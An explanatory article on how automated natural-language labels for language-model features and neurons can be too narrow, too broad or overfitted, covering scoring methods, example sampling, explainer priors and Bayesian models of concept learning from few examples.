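# Overfitted natural-language explanations of model features and how to detect them

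## What a feature explanation claims and how it can fail

A feature explanation is a short, plain-language description of what makes one small part of a neural network respond. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, use these explanations to label the parts of large language models, and since 2023 they have mostly had other language models write them. The labels are often wrong. A label can be overfitted, meaning that it fits the few examples its writer saw but fails on the many other inputs that produce the same response.

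A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its value on a piece of text is its activation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The word "feature" covers both neurons and directions, and a feature's activation on an input is a single number.

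Most of the features that researchers now label come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features out of many. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the internal state x into a much longer list of features, f = σ(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e), where each entry of f is one feature, W_e is a matrix of learned weights, the b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function. A decoder then rebuilds the state as x̂ = W_d f + b_dec. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The squared term falls as x̂ gets closer to x, while the λ term, which adds up the sizes of the entries of f, pushes most of those entries to zero.

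An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation goes wrong. Nobody reads through that many by hand. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), Anthropic's researchers had to search their features instead, and found that automatic labels helped by giving each feature a kind of "variable name".

### The explain-and-score procedure

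Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, devised the procedure that most labelling still follows:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and collect passages that activate the feature, with the activation of each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Show some of these passages to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it to summarize what they have in common.
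3. Give the summary to another language model, the scorer, and ask it to predict the feature's activations on a set of passages. The closer the predictions come to the real activations, the higher the score.

The original study used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score the explanations. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, based each explanation on the 20 that activated the neuron most, and scored it mainly by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported, in an announcement with the same title as the study, that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

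Later pipelines follow the same steps with different settings. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. In most of their tests, the scorer only has to tell activating passages from non-activating ones, not predict how strong each activation is. One of their features was active on "will return", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer summarized these as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal. In June 2026, He and colleagues still used labels of the 2023 type, from the public feature library Neuronpedia, as a baseline.

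### An explanation as a claim about a set of inputs

To test an explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003", one has to turn it into a claim about particular inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the strictest such claim, that the neuron activates on every string the explanation describes and on no others. The set of strings it describes is called its extension. Here the extension contains "2001", but also "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other phrasings, so any test can cover only a finite sample.

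Within such a sample, let E be the inputs in the extension and A the inputs that activate the feature. Then:

- recall = |E ∩ A| / |A|, the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers;
- precision = |E ∩ A| / |E|, the share of covered inputs that activate the feature.

Both ratios depend on the cutoff for "activate". Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts only a top fraction of activations, such as the highest 5 percent. A stricter cutoff shrinks A, so precision can only fall or stay the same, while recall will tend to rise for a label written from the strongest examples. Two studies can therefore correctly report different figures for the same label.

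The extension of an explanation can be hard to determine. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark, and whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". Such wording leaves the extension partly up to the reader, which in an automated pipeline is the scorer. *DECODE* points out that SAE features come without a correct explanation to check against, and that different explainers often produce contradictory explanations for the same feature.

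Huang and colleagues measured both ratios for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so even these high-scoring explanations missed about half of the activating text in the test. GPT-4 wrote these neuron explanations in 2023, and the figures may not apply to current explainers or to SAE features.

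Some papers use precision and recall the other way round. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that false positives and false negatives change places when the feature is treated as a detector for the concept, rather than the explanation as a prediction of the feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, take the detector view when they grade SAE features on how well they pick out words by first letter. So does *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), where a feature that activates on 7 of 10 words beginning with S has a recall of 70 percent. In the terms used here, the explanation "words beginning with S" has a *precision* of 70 percent on those ten words. Confusing the two conventions reverses the diagnosis, because a "high-precision, low-recall" feature in the sense of Chanin and colleagues has an explanation that is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025),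 in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a related term, sensitivity, as the share of new texts resembling a feature's examples that activate the feature. Sensitivity grades the feature itself, and they measure it without writing an explanation.

### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues give an invented example of a neuron that activates only on pets (dogs and cats). The test collection has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table compares four candidate explanations and adds another ratio, intersection over union (IoU). IoU is |E ∩ A| / |E ∪ A|, the number of inputs that are both covered and activating divided by the number that are either.

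| Explanation | Images it covers | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | the two dogs | 0.67 (2 of 3) | 1 (2 of 2) | 0.67 (2 of 3) |
| cat | the cat | 0.33 (1 of 3) | 1 (1 of 1) | 0.33 (1 of 3) |
| pet | the dogs and the cat | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) |
| animal | all six | 1 (3 of 3) | 0.5 (3 of 6) | 0.5 (3 of 6) |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, so neither measure alone can single out "pet". IoU reaches 1 only for "pet", and its value is the same whether the feature or the explanation is treated as the detector. Scoring formulas differ in whether the score drops for explanations that are too broad, too narrow, or both.

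"Pet" and "dog or cat" apply to the same images among these six, so every ratio in the table would be identical for both. Telling the two explanations apart would require another image, such as one of a hamster.

### Four kinds of failure

An explanation is too narrow when it leaves out many of the inputs that activate the feature. GPT-4 explained one GPT-2 XL neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that replaced a negligible impact with a drastic one, or a minor turning point with a major one, and the neuron activated about as much on the large changes as on the small ones. They also manually inspected 100 explanations that had missed activating inputs. At least 6 had left out an antonym in this way. More often, the neuron also responded to another coherent concept with no clear link to the explanation, so a narrow explanation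 can accurately describe part of a neuron's behaviour.

Conversely, an explanation is too broad when its extension includes many inputs that leave the feature inactive. In their contribution notes, Bills and colleagues credit their coauthor Leo Gao with first noticing that explanations were "overly broad". More recently, He and colleagues examined a feature of the Gemma 2 9B model that appears to respond to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia's explanation was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML templates, written to match that explanation, produced an activation of zero, while a sentence written from an explanation that named Dart produced 135.54. These two sentences show that the broad explanation covers some text that leaves the feature inactive, but not how much.

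Some explanations are both too broad and too narrow, covering inputs that don't activate the feature and missing others that do. Huang and colleagues found this with a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week". The neuron also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that failed to activate it were ones without "on" in front of them. The explanation omits the preposition, so making it wider or narrower would not fix it.

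A gerrymandered explanation joins unrelated conditions, or lists items, to fit the examples at hand. Paulo and colleagues print one that begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", although they had instructed the explainer not to list possible interpretations. It scored 0.70 and 0.57 on two tests where an explanation taken from a random feature scores about 0.51. The word "objects" alone covers much of the language, so this explanation is probably too broad as well. Being too broad is a separate fault, since gerrymandering is about how the covered cases are grouped and can occur with low recall, low precision or both. An untidy explanation can also be accurate if the feature itself is untidy. Chanin and colleagues apply the word "gerrymandered" to features, such as one that activates on most words beginning with S but not on "short", and an accurate explanation of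 that feature has to include the exception.

### How a sentence can overfit

An explanation is overfitted when it fits the examples shown to the explainer clearly better than it fits fresh inputs that activate the same feature. Suppose the explainer for the pets neuron was shown only the two dogs and produced "dog". Recall is 1 on those images and 0 on the cat, the one activating image it was not shown. Pooling all three gives the 0.67 in the table, which hides the gap. That is a good reason for Oikarinen and colleagues' rule that the data used to evaluate an explanation should not overlap with the data used to write it. "Animal" is also a bad explanation, though only inputs that leave the neuron inactive reveal this. It is not overfitted, because it covers the cat and the dogs equally well.

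A curve can overfit when it has enough adjustable coefficients to bend through every data point. A ten-word explanation has no coefficients, but it can overfit because the explainer chooses it from an enormous number of possible descriptions to suit the passages in front of it. Suppose an explanation covers 80 percent of a feature's activating inputs. The chance that it covers five randomly drawn ones is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. For twenty, the chance drops to 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87, but among a thousand different explanations with the same recall, one would still expect about a dozen to fit all twenty. The twenty examples are not enough to distinguish these from an explanation that covers every activating input.

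That calculation assumes random draws, but the original procedure uses the strongest activations as examples. These can resemble one another far more than they resemble the rest, so a narrow explanation can fit them all without a coincidence. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples led the explainer to write about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from across the whole range of activations led to a wider explanation that added zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. The wider explanation classified test passages with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.93 on two tests, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. Yet it looks more like a list contrived to fit its examples, so an explanation's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is overfitted. Even fresh test passages usually come from the same kind of text as the examples, and OpenAI warned in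 2023 that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on other kinds of text, since they describe only a correlation.

Researchers already use labels to choose features in safety work. For example, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses Neuronpedia explanations to judge which features of a Llama model are safety-related, then uses those features to help select training prompts. If researchers search the labels for every feature that responds to harmful requests, they will miss one whose label mentions only bomb-making, even if it activates on harmful requests of every kind. Anyone who builds a monitor or training set from the results will then have an incomplete list and no sign that anything is missing.

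## Choosing the examples the explainer sees

The usual practice, which Paulo and colleagues criticize, is to show the explainer only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. This can leave out whole categories of text that also activate it. Suppose a feature activates on many kinds of harmful requests, but the top twenty passages are all about bomb-making. An explainer that sees only those passages may write "bomb-making". That describes the passages correctly, so the error comes from how they were chosen.

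### How a cut-off list produces a narrow explanation

Suppose a feature responds to all legal text, but most strongly to contracts, and activates on 1,000 passages in some collection. The 200 passages from contracts have activations above 6, averaging 8. The other 800, from court rulings, statutes and wills, have activations below 5, averaging 2. The 20 strongest passages are all from contracts, so an explainer shown only those writes "contract clauses".

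That explanation covers every example the explainer saw, but its recall over all 1,000 activating passages is only 0.2. Showing the explainer more of the list would not help unless the examples went past the 200th passage. Testing the explanation on passages the explainer hasn't seen might not help either. If the researcher uses the passages ranked 21 to 40, recall stays at 1, because those also come from the top of the list and are contracts too.

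Picking five of the 1,000 passages at random would quickly expose the problem, because the chance that all five are contracts is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

Some real features have a similar shape. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a Claude 3 Sonnet feature whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The researchers had another model rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features, and the match got worse as the activations got weaker. They suggest that activation strength may reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, that the feature may respond weakly to related ideas, or that the SAE may have separated its features imperfectly. The reason matters for labelling because a wider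 label is an improvement only if the weak activations are meaningful. If they are mostly noise, "the Golden Gate Bridge" is the better label.

### The text collection is a selection too

In 2021, researchers described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset could seem to share a single, simple concept, while the top sentences in another dataset could suggest a different one. The neuron encoded something far more complex. Linear combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not by itself remove it. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, which contain only narrow slices of possible English sentences. They advised testing hypotheses on several datasets.

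The geometry may be specific to BERT, but a narrow collection of text can lead to overfitted explanations of any model's features. If the legal feature's examples came from a collection of computer code, most of the legal text would be software licences, and the explainer would probably write "software licences". Sampling the examples differently would not add a will or a court ruling, because the collection contains none.

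Even a broad collection of text can contain few or no activations of some features, which leaves the researcher little to choose from. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the Gemma 2 9B model. In 10 million tokens of web text, 15 percent of its features never activated, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. When they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1 and 15 percent.

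In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that switching between the Pile and C4, two seemingly similar general web collections, changed which features seemed well explained. On one common score, the ten best features from each collection overlapped less than chance would predict. They ask researchers to report which collection they used, how many examples they drew, how they selected them and how many times they repeated the draw.

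### How much lies outside the strongest activations

Leaving out a feature's weaker activations would do little harm if they had almost no effect on the model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect of activations for the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron's activation to zero at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (its prediction error) changed on each of 50,000 images. The neuron's impact I(x) on image x is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total.

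They then ranked the images by activation and asked what share of the total impact the strongest ones account for. For the top fraction β of images,

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images.

If all images mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Strongest images included | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
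| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

MILAN, an earlier method for describing neurons, used the 15 images that activated each neuron most strongly, and CLIP-Dissect, another earlier method, used the top 100. In both cases, these images account for less than 2 percent of the average neuron's impact.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, by contrast, treats very weak activations as not especially meaningful and says that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. The ResNet figures are compatible with that claim if it refers to single inputs. The top 0.2 percent of images carry only 1.5 percent of the impact because there are so few of them, but each one has, on average, about 7.5 times the impact of an average image.

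These percentages do not carry over directly to SAE features, most of which are inactive on more than 99.9 percent of text. Oikarinen and Weng did not run the comparable test for SAE features, which would measure how a feature's effect divides between strong and weak activations on the few inputs where it is active.

They also found that a neuron's weaker activations can respond to different things from its stronger ones. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds, but to different types of bird at different strengths, much as the legal feature favours contracts. Neuron 136 responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. An accurate description of neuron 136 has to mention both, even though this will make it look contrived.

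Their remedy is a linear explanation, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …,

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image and w is its weight. Oikarinen and Weng build one in three steps:

1. Estimate every P(c|x) for a long list of concepts, using human labels or a model that matches images with text.
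2. Fit weights that predict the neuron's activation across the whole range, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Add concepts one at a time from the most heavily weighted candidates, and stop at ten or when another concept improves the prediction too little.

The explanation for neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For the legal feature, a linear explanation could give contracts a weight of 8 and other legal documents a weight of 2, a difference that the phrase "legal text" cannot express. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neurons' real activations with predicted ones, linear explanations scored more than three times as high as explanations from earlier methods.

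A longer list of concepts can also overfit, since each added concept may fit a chance pattern in the data. Oikarinen and Weng therefore fitted the weights on 70 percent of the images and kept the rest for validation and testing. The method also can't use a concept that is missing from its list of candidates.

### Ways of sampling

One option is to show the explainer only the examples that activate the feature most strongly, since these tend to show a pattern clearly. Atkinson and Feucht report that the OpenAI team behind the 2023 procedure also tried random examples, but found highly activating ones more effective for writing explanations. They say the team used 20 examples, while Oikarinen and Weng say it used five. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) still takes this approach. It ranks stored examples from Neuronpedia by their highest activation, removes duplicates and keeps up to 12.

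**Sampling across activation levels.** In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) use a typical method. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce a model component's output from that component's input. To explain a feature, they ranked its activating passages by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups and took four passages of 32 tokens from each. They showed the explainer all 40 passages with the active tokens highlighted. For scoring, they used 50 activating passages, five from each group, and 50 non-activating ones.

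With the legal feature, contracts would fill the top two groups and supply 8 of the 40 examples. A plain random draw of 40 would also contain 8 contracts on average, so dividing the passages into groups mainly keeps that number from varying by chance. Random draws are simpler, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used them in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* for explanations made of word patterns. They built each explanation from up to 16 random activating passages and kept another 16 to measure recall. Either method can miss rare kinds of text. If wills make up 1 percent of the activating passages, 40 random examples will include no will about two times in three.

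Paulo and colleagues compared three of these options in their earlier study, on more than 500 SAE features. They drew test passages equally from all ten activation levels and added the same total number of non-activating passages. In the detection test, the scorer judges whether a passage activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding test uses a small model to measure how closely each passage matches the explanation. The table shows median scores.

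| Examples shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| From all ten levels | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The differences are small compared with the spread between features, where the middle half of scores covers about 20 points. Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating text but worse at recognizing weak activations, a tradeoff that a single score partly hides. The number of examples also made little difference. Increasing it from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 did no better than 40. This may be a limit of the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, and newer models may make better use of more examples.

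The choice of examples can greatly affect the explanation of an individual feature. The "buffer" feature got a much better explanation when the explainer saw examples from the whole range. Another feature got a much worse one, because the weaker examples hid the pattern. From the strongest examples alone, the explainer described the feature as being about food, often leftovers, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. From the whole range, it described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance.

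Neither method is therefore a safe default for every feature. A researcher could have the explainer write one explanation from the strongest examples and another from examples across the whole activation range, then keep whichever scores better on passages from all activation levels. The chosen explanation would need a final score on fresh passages, because choosing the better of two is a way of fitting to the passages used to compare them.

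**Sampling weighted by activation** is a compromise in which each passage's chance of selection is proportional to its activation. For the legal feature, the 200 contracts have a total activation of 1,600, as do the 800 other passages, so about half the examples would be contracts. The explainer would see many examples of the strongest pattern as well as some rulings and statutes. Very weak activations, which are the most likely to be noise, would rarely appear. Paulo and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, so the case for it is based on reasoning rather than measured results.

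**Adding non-activating text.** Passages that leave a feature inactive can correct an explanation that is too broad, because they show where the feature stops, which activating passages alone do not. They cannot fix the "contract clauses" label, which is too narrow, because no amount of non-activating text would reveal that court rulings also activate the feature. Adding these passages also shifts the explainer's evidence from examples of the concept (strong sampling) towards a labelled mixture (weak sampling).

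Random non-activating passages are of limited use because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, they are so diverse that a given token is unlikely to appear in them. They therefore cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in one context. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples instead from features whose directions in the model lie close to that of the feature under study. For the legal feature, these might be political speeches or insurance advertisements, which would test the limits of "legal text" better than a soup recipe would.

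### What the explainer expects to find

The explainer's answer also depends on the model's prior, and the passages may influence it less than one would expect. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked language models to propose rules that separate two classes, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, or chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. They ran each of five tasks with and without labelled examples, then measured how well a model given the proposed rule in a separate prompt could classify new cases.

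With simple prompting of GPT-4o, the best rules averaged 68.6 percent accuracy whether or not the model had seen 30 examples. Swapping the labels, so that fake reviews counted as genuine, usually changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, though the change was about 4.5 points on the hotel reviews. Showing examples of only one class also made little difference. In a smaller test, the model received six texts that supposedly showed positive sentiment and had to name the ones that supported its rule. Even when five of the six were negative, it avoided citing the negative ones.

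The result is weaker evidence about feature explanations than it first appears, because the prompts described each task. A model told to look for fake reviews can use what it learned about them in training, but an explainer has to infer a feature's topic from the passages. Once the passages suggest a familiar category, the explainer may settle on it and ignore whatever does not fit. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues used even allows the explainer to leave out examples: "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them."

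He and colleagues report a possible case. Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature was "third-person singular verbs", but text written to match it failed to activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The example does not prove that the explainer's expectations caused the error, but a standard grammatical category is the sort of answer a language model would easily produce.

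An explainer's expectations can also offset a narrow sample. If it sees twenty contracts, it may write "legal documents" because that is a common way to describe them. That explanation would happen to be right for the legal feature, but too broad for a feature that responds only to contracts. Top-activating examples can therefore lead to explanations that are too narrow or too broad, depending on the feature and on how far the explainer generalizes.

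### Which error is more common?

Researchers have complained more about explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues argue that explanations can have good recall but poor precision, and that the 2023 scoring method gives such explanations high scores. Their example is a neuron that activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" scores well. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. They do not report how often ordinary English explanations have this problem, because they found it too expensive to measure precision with GPT-4 as the scorer.

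*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often feature descriptions are too broad. Language models turned a subset of the descriptions into regular expressions (search patterns for text), and the researchers compared the matches with the real activations. About half the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers call the check informal, and it suits features that respond to particular words much better than features for sarcasm or legal reasoning.

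The same study shows how a gap in the text collection can make an explanation too broad. Suppose a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the collection contains no other use of "Tom". The explainer will probably leave out the condition about "Hello", and the test will not catch the omission because it draws on the same collection. More careful sampling cannhelp, so someone would have to write a sentence in which "Tom" does not follow "Hello".

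There is also evidence that explanations are too narrow. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, recall was lower than precision on average, so the share of activating text that the explanations missed was larger than the share of text they covered that left the neuron inactive. Paulo and colleagues note that many other studies score explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. That mixture makes recall look better than it is, because a narrow explanation and the activating test passages both come from the top of the activation range. This kind of test may explain part of the reputation for high recall.

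None of these studies reports what share of explanations is too narrow. The low average recall in the audit could come from many explanations that each miss about half the activating text, or from some that miss nearly all of it and others that miss very little. Neurons with several unrelated roles also lower the average. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes close to counting bad labels. It examined cases in which a trained explainer had received the lowest score and attributed 43.5 percent of them to poor automatic labels in the reference data. However, it sorted those labels into ambiguous and incorrect ones, and either group could include labels that were too narrow or too broad. Excess breadth is better documented than excess narrowness, but nobody has shown that it is more common.

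## What people infer from a few examples

Twenty passages from contracts fit both the explanations "contract clauses" and "legal text". People face the same problem when they learn a word. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog" could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Psychologists have worked out how a rational learner would choose among these meanings and have tested whether people choose that way. Their theory explains when it is reasonable to interpret examples narrowly, and why examples chosen for their activation strength can mislead even a perfect reasoner.

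### Concepts as sets

The theory is Bayesian, which means that a learner starts with some degree of belief in each possible concept and revises it by the rules of probability as examples arrive. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), applied it to a guessing game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees a few numbers that it accepts and judges which others it would accept. The calculation has four parts:

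1. List the hypotheses. Each one is a set of numbers, such as the even numbers or the numbers from 10 to 20. A hypothesis is therefore the same kind of thing as the extension of an explanation.
2. Give each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h), which is how plausible it seems before any examples.
3. Work out the likelihood P(X|h), the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the true concept. If h leaves out any of the examples, its likelihood is zero.
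4. Combine the two into a posterior probability, P(h|X) = P(X|h)P(h) / Σ P(X|h′)P(h′), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses.

The learner estimates the probability that a new number belongs by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it, which is called hypothesis averaging. If "even numbers" has a posterior of 0.7 and "multiples of ten" has 0.3, then 20 belongs with probability 1 and 22 with probability 0.7.

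An explanation of a feature usually states one hypothesis and omits the rest. An explainer that assigns 60 percent probability to "contracts" and 40 percent to "legal text" will probably write "contracts", and a reader won't learn how close the two were.

### The size principle

The likelihood depends on how someone chose the examples. Navarro, Dry and Lee illustrate this with two cover stories in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012). In one, a local guide gives a traveller delicious fruit. In the other, the traveller gathers fruit more or less at random and finds out which tastes good.

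The guide draws examples from the concept itself, which is strong sampling. If the concept contains |h| items and each is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|. For n independent draws, the probabilities multiply:

P(X|h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ.

The traveller who gathers fruit at random is sampling weakly. The concept determines how each fruit is labelled but doesn't affect the chance of picking it up. Every hypothesis that agrees with the labels therefore has the same likelihood, which by convention is 1. Further examples can eliminate hypotheses, but they don't change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

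According to the size principle, under strong sampling, the likelihood of a smaller hypothesis h₁ exceeds that of a larger one h₂ by a factor of (|h₂|/|h₁|)ⁿ for n examples that fit both. Suppose the program accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, counting from 2. The first example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and all four together favour it by about 4,800 to 1. "Even numbers" also fits all four examples, but four even numbers chosen at random would very rarely all be powers of two.

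The same reasoning works for a continuous quantity, where each hypothesis is a range and its size is the length of that range. Suppose a doctor wants to know which levels of a hormone are healthy and has measured a few healthy patients, the highest at 60. The table compares two hypotheses. The narrow one is the smallest range that contains all the measurements, and the wide one extends 10 units further at each end, so it reaches 70. The last column gives the probability that 70 is healthy, assuming that these are the only two hypotheses and that they were equally plausible before the measurements.

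| Levels in healthy patients | Narrow range | Wide range | Likelihood of wide relative to narrow | Probability that 70 is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 30 | 30–60 | 20–70 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 60, 57, 52 | 52–60 | 42–70 | 0.023 | 2.3% |
| 60, 58, 59 | 58–60 | 48–70 | 0.00075 | 0.08% |
| 60, 52 | 52–60 | 42–70 | 0.082 | 7.5% |
| 60, 52, 57, 55 | 52–60 | 42–70 | 0.0067 | 0.7% |
| 60, 52, 57, 55, 58, 55, 53, 56 | 52–60 | 42–70 | 0.00004 | 0.004% |

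The case for the wide range gets weaker when the same number of patients have levels closer together, as in the first three rows, and when more patients span the same range, as in the last three. Under weak sampling, the last column would be 50 percent in every row.

Top-activating passages tend to be numerous and alike, the combination that most strongly favours a narrow hypothesis. If they were random draws from everything that activates the feature, the narrow hypothesis would be correct. For the legal feature, "legal text" covers five times as many activating passages as "contracts", so each random passage that came from a contract would favour "contracts" by 5 to 1.

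### Why the learner doesn't just list the examples

On its own, the size principle favours gerrymandered hypotheses. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only the four numbers in the example, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴ times that of "powers of two", or about five times as high. Xu and Tenenbaum point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007) that if every possible set had the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set of examples itself, and the learner would never generalize.

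Only the prior can prevent this. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four numbers from 100. Suppose a player thinks the concept is as likely to be "powers of two" as some arbitrary list of four numbers. The lists are equally arbitrary, so they share their half of the prior equally, and each gets about one 3.9-millionth of what "powers of two" gets. The likelihood is five times higher for the list that matches the examples than for the rule, but that still leaves the list more than 700,000 times less probable.

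In Tenenbaum's model of the number game, most possible sets of numbers have a prior probability of zero. The model has 5,083 hypotheses, which are either simple mathematical properties, such as squares and multiples of small numbers, or ranges of consecutive numbers. Half of the prior probability is split equally among the mathematical properties, and the rest is split among the ranges, with more for those of intermediate length.

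Eight people played the game, rating how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the concept. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for 8 than for 9, and for 17 than for 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, their ratings fell gradually, dropping below one half about two or three units beyond the examples. The size principle only weakly favors the narrowest range in this case, because "16 to 23" is only slightly smaller than "15 to 24".

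Tenenbaum compared the ratings with the predictions of the full model and two reduced versions. The full model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the ratings. Without the size principle, the figure fell to 74 percent, mainly because the model did not become more selective after several examples. A version that kept the size principle but replaced averaging with the single smallest consistent hypothesis accounted for only 47 percent. It did well when the examples fit an obvious rule but was too conservative otherwise.

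People therefore seem to combine a preference for small sets with a strong sense of which sets are natural, and to keep several possibilities open when the examples don't settle which is right. Eight people and a few hand-picked sets of numbers are weak evidence, though, and numbers have unusually clear-cut rules.

### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle on words whose candidate meanings are nested. All Dalmatians are dogs and all dogs are animals, so if "fep" is used for one Dalmatian, it could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". All three meanings are still possible after three Dalmatians in a row, but if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that every example was a Dalmatian.

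In one experiment, 22 adults saw photographs labelled with invented words such as "fep", and were then asked to pick out the other feps from 24 test photographs. Some trials gave one example and others gave three, and the three could be almost identical (three Dalmatians), of the same everyday kind (three different dogs) or more varied (three different animals). The test photographs included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. The experiment also used matching sets of vegetables and vehicles, and the percentages below are averages over all three sets.

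After seeing one Dalmatian, people chose 96 percent of the other Dalmatians, 76 percent of the other dogs and 9 percent of the other animals. After seeing three Dalmatians, they still chose 95 percent of the other Dalmatians, but only 16 percent of the other dogs and 1 percent of the other animals. The two extra examples made people much less willing to apply the word to dogs in general, although both were consistent with the word meaning "dog".

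Varied examples had the opposite effect. When the examples were three different dogs, people chose 91 percent of the other dogs, up from 76 percent, but only 4 percent of the animals that weren't dogs. When the examples were three different animals, they chose 87 percent of the other animals. In each case, people settled on the smallest natural category that contained all the examples.

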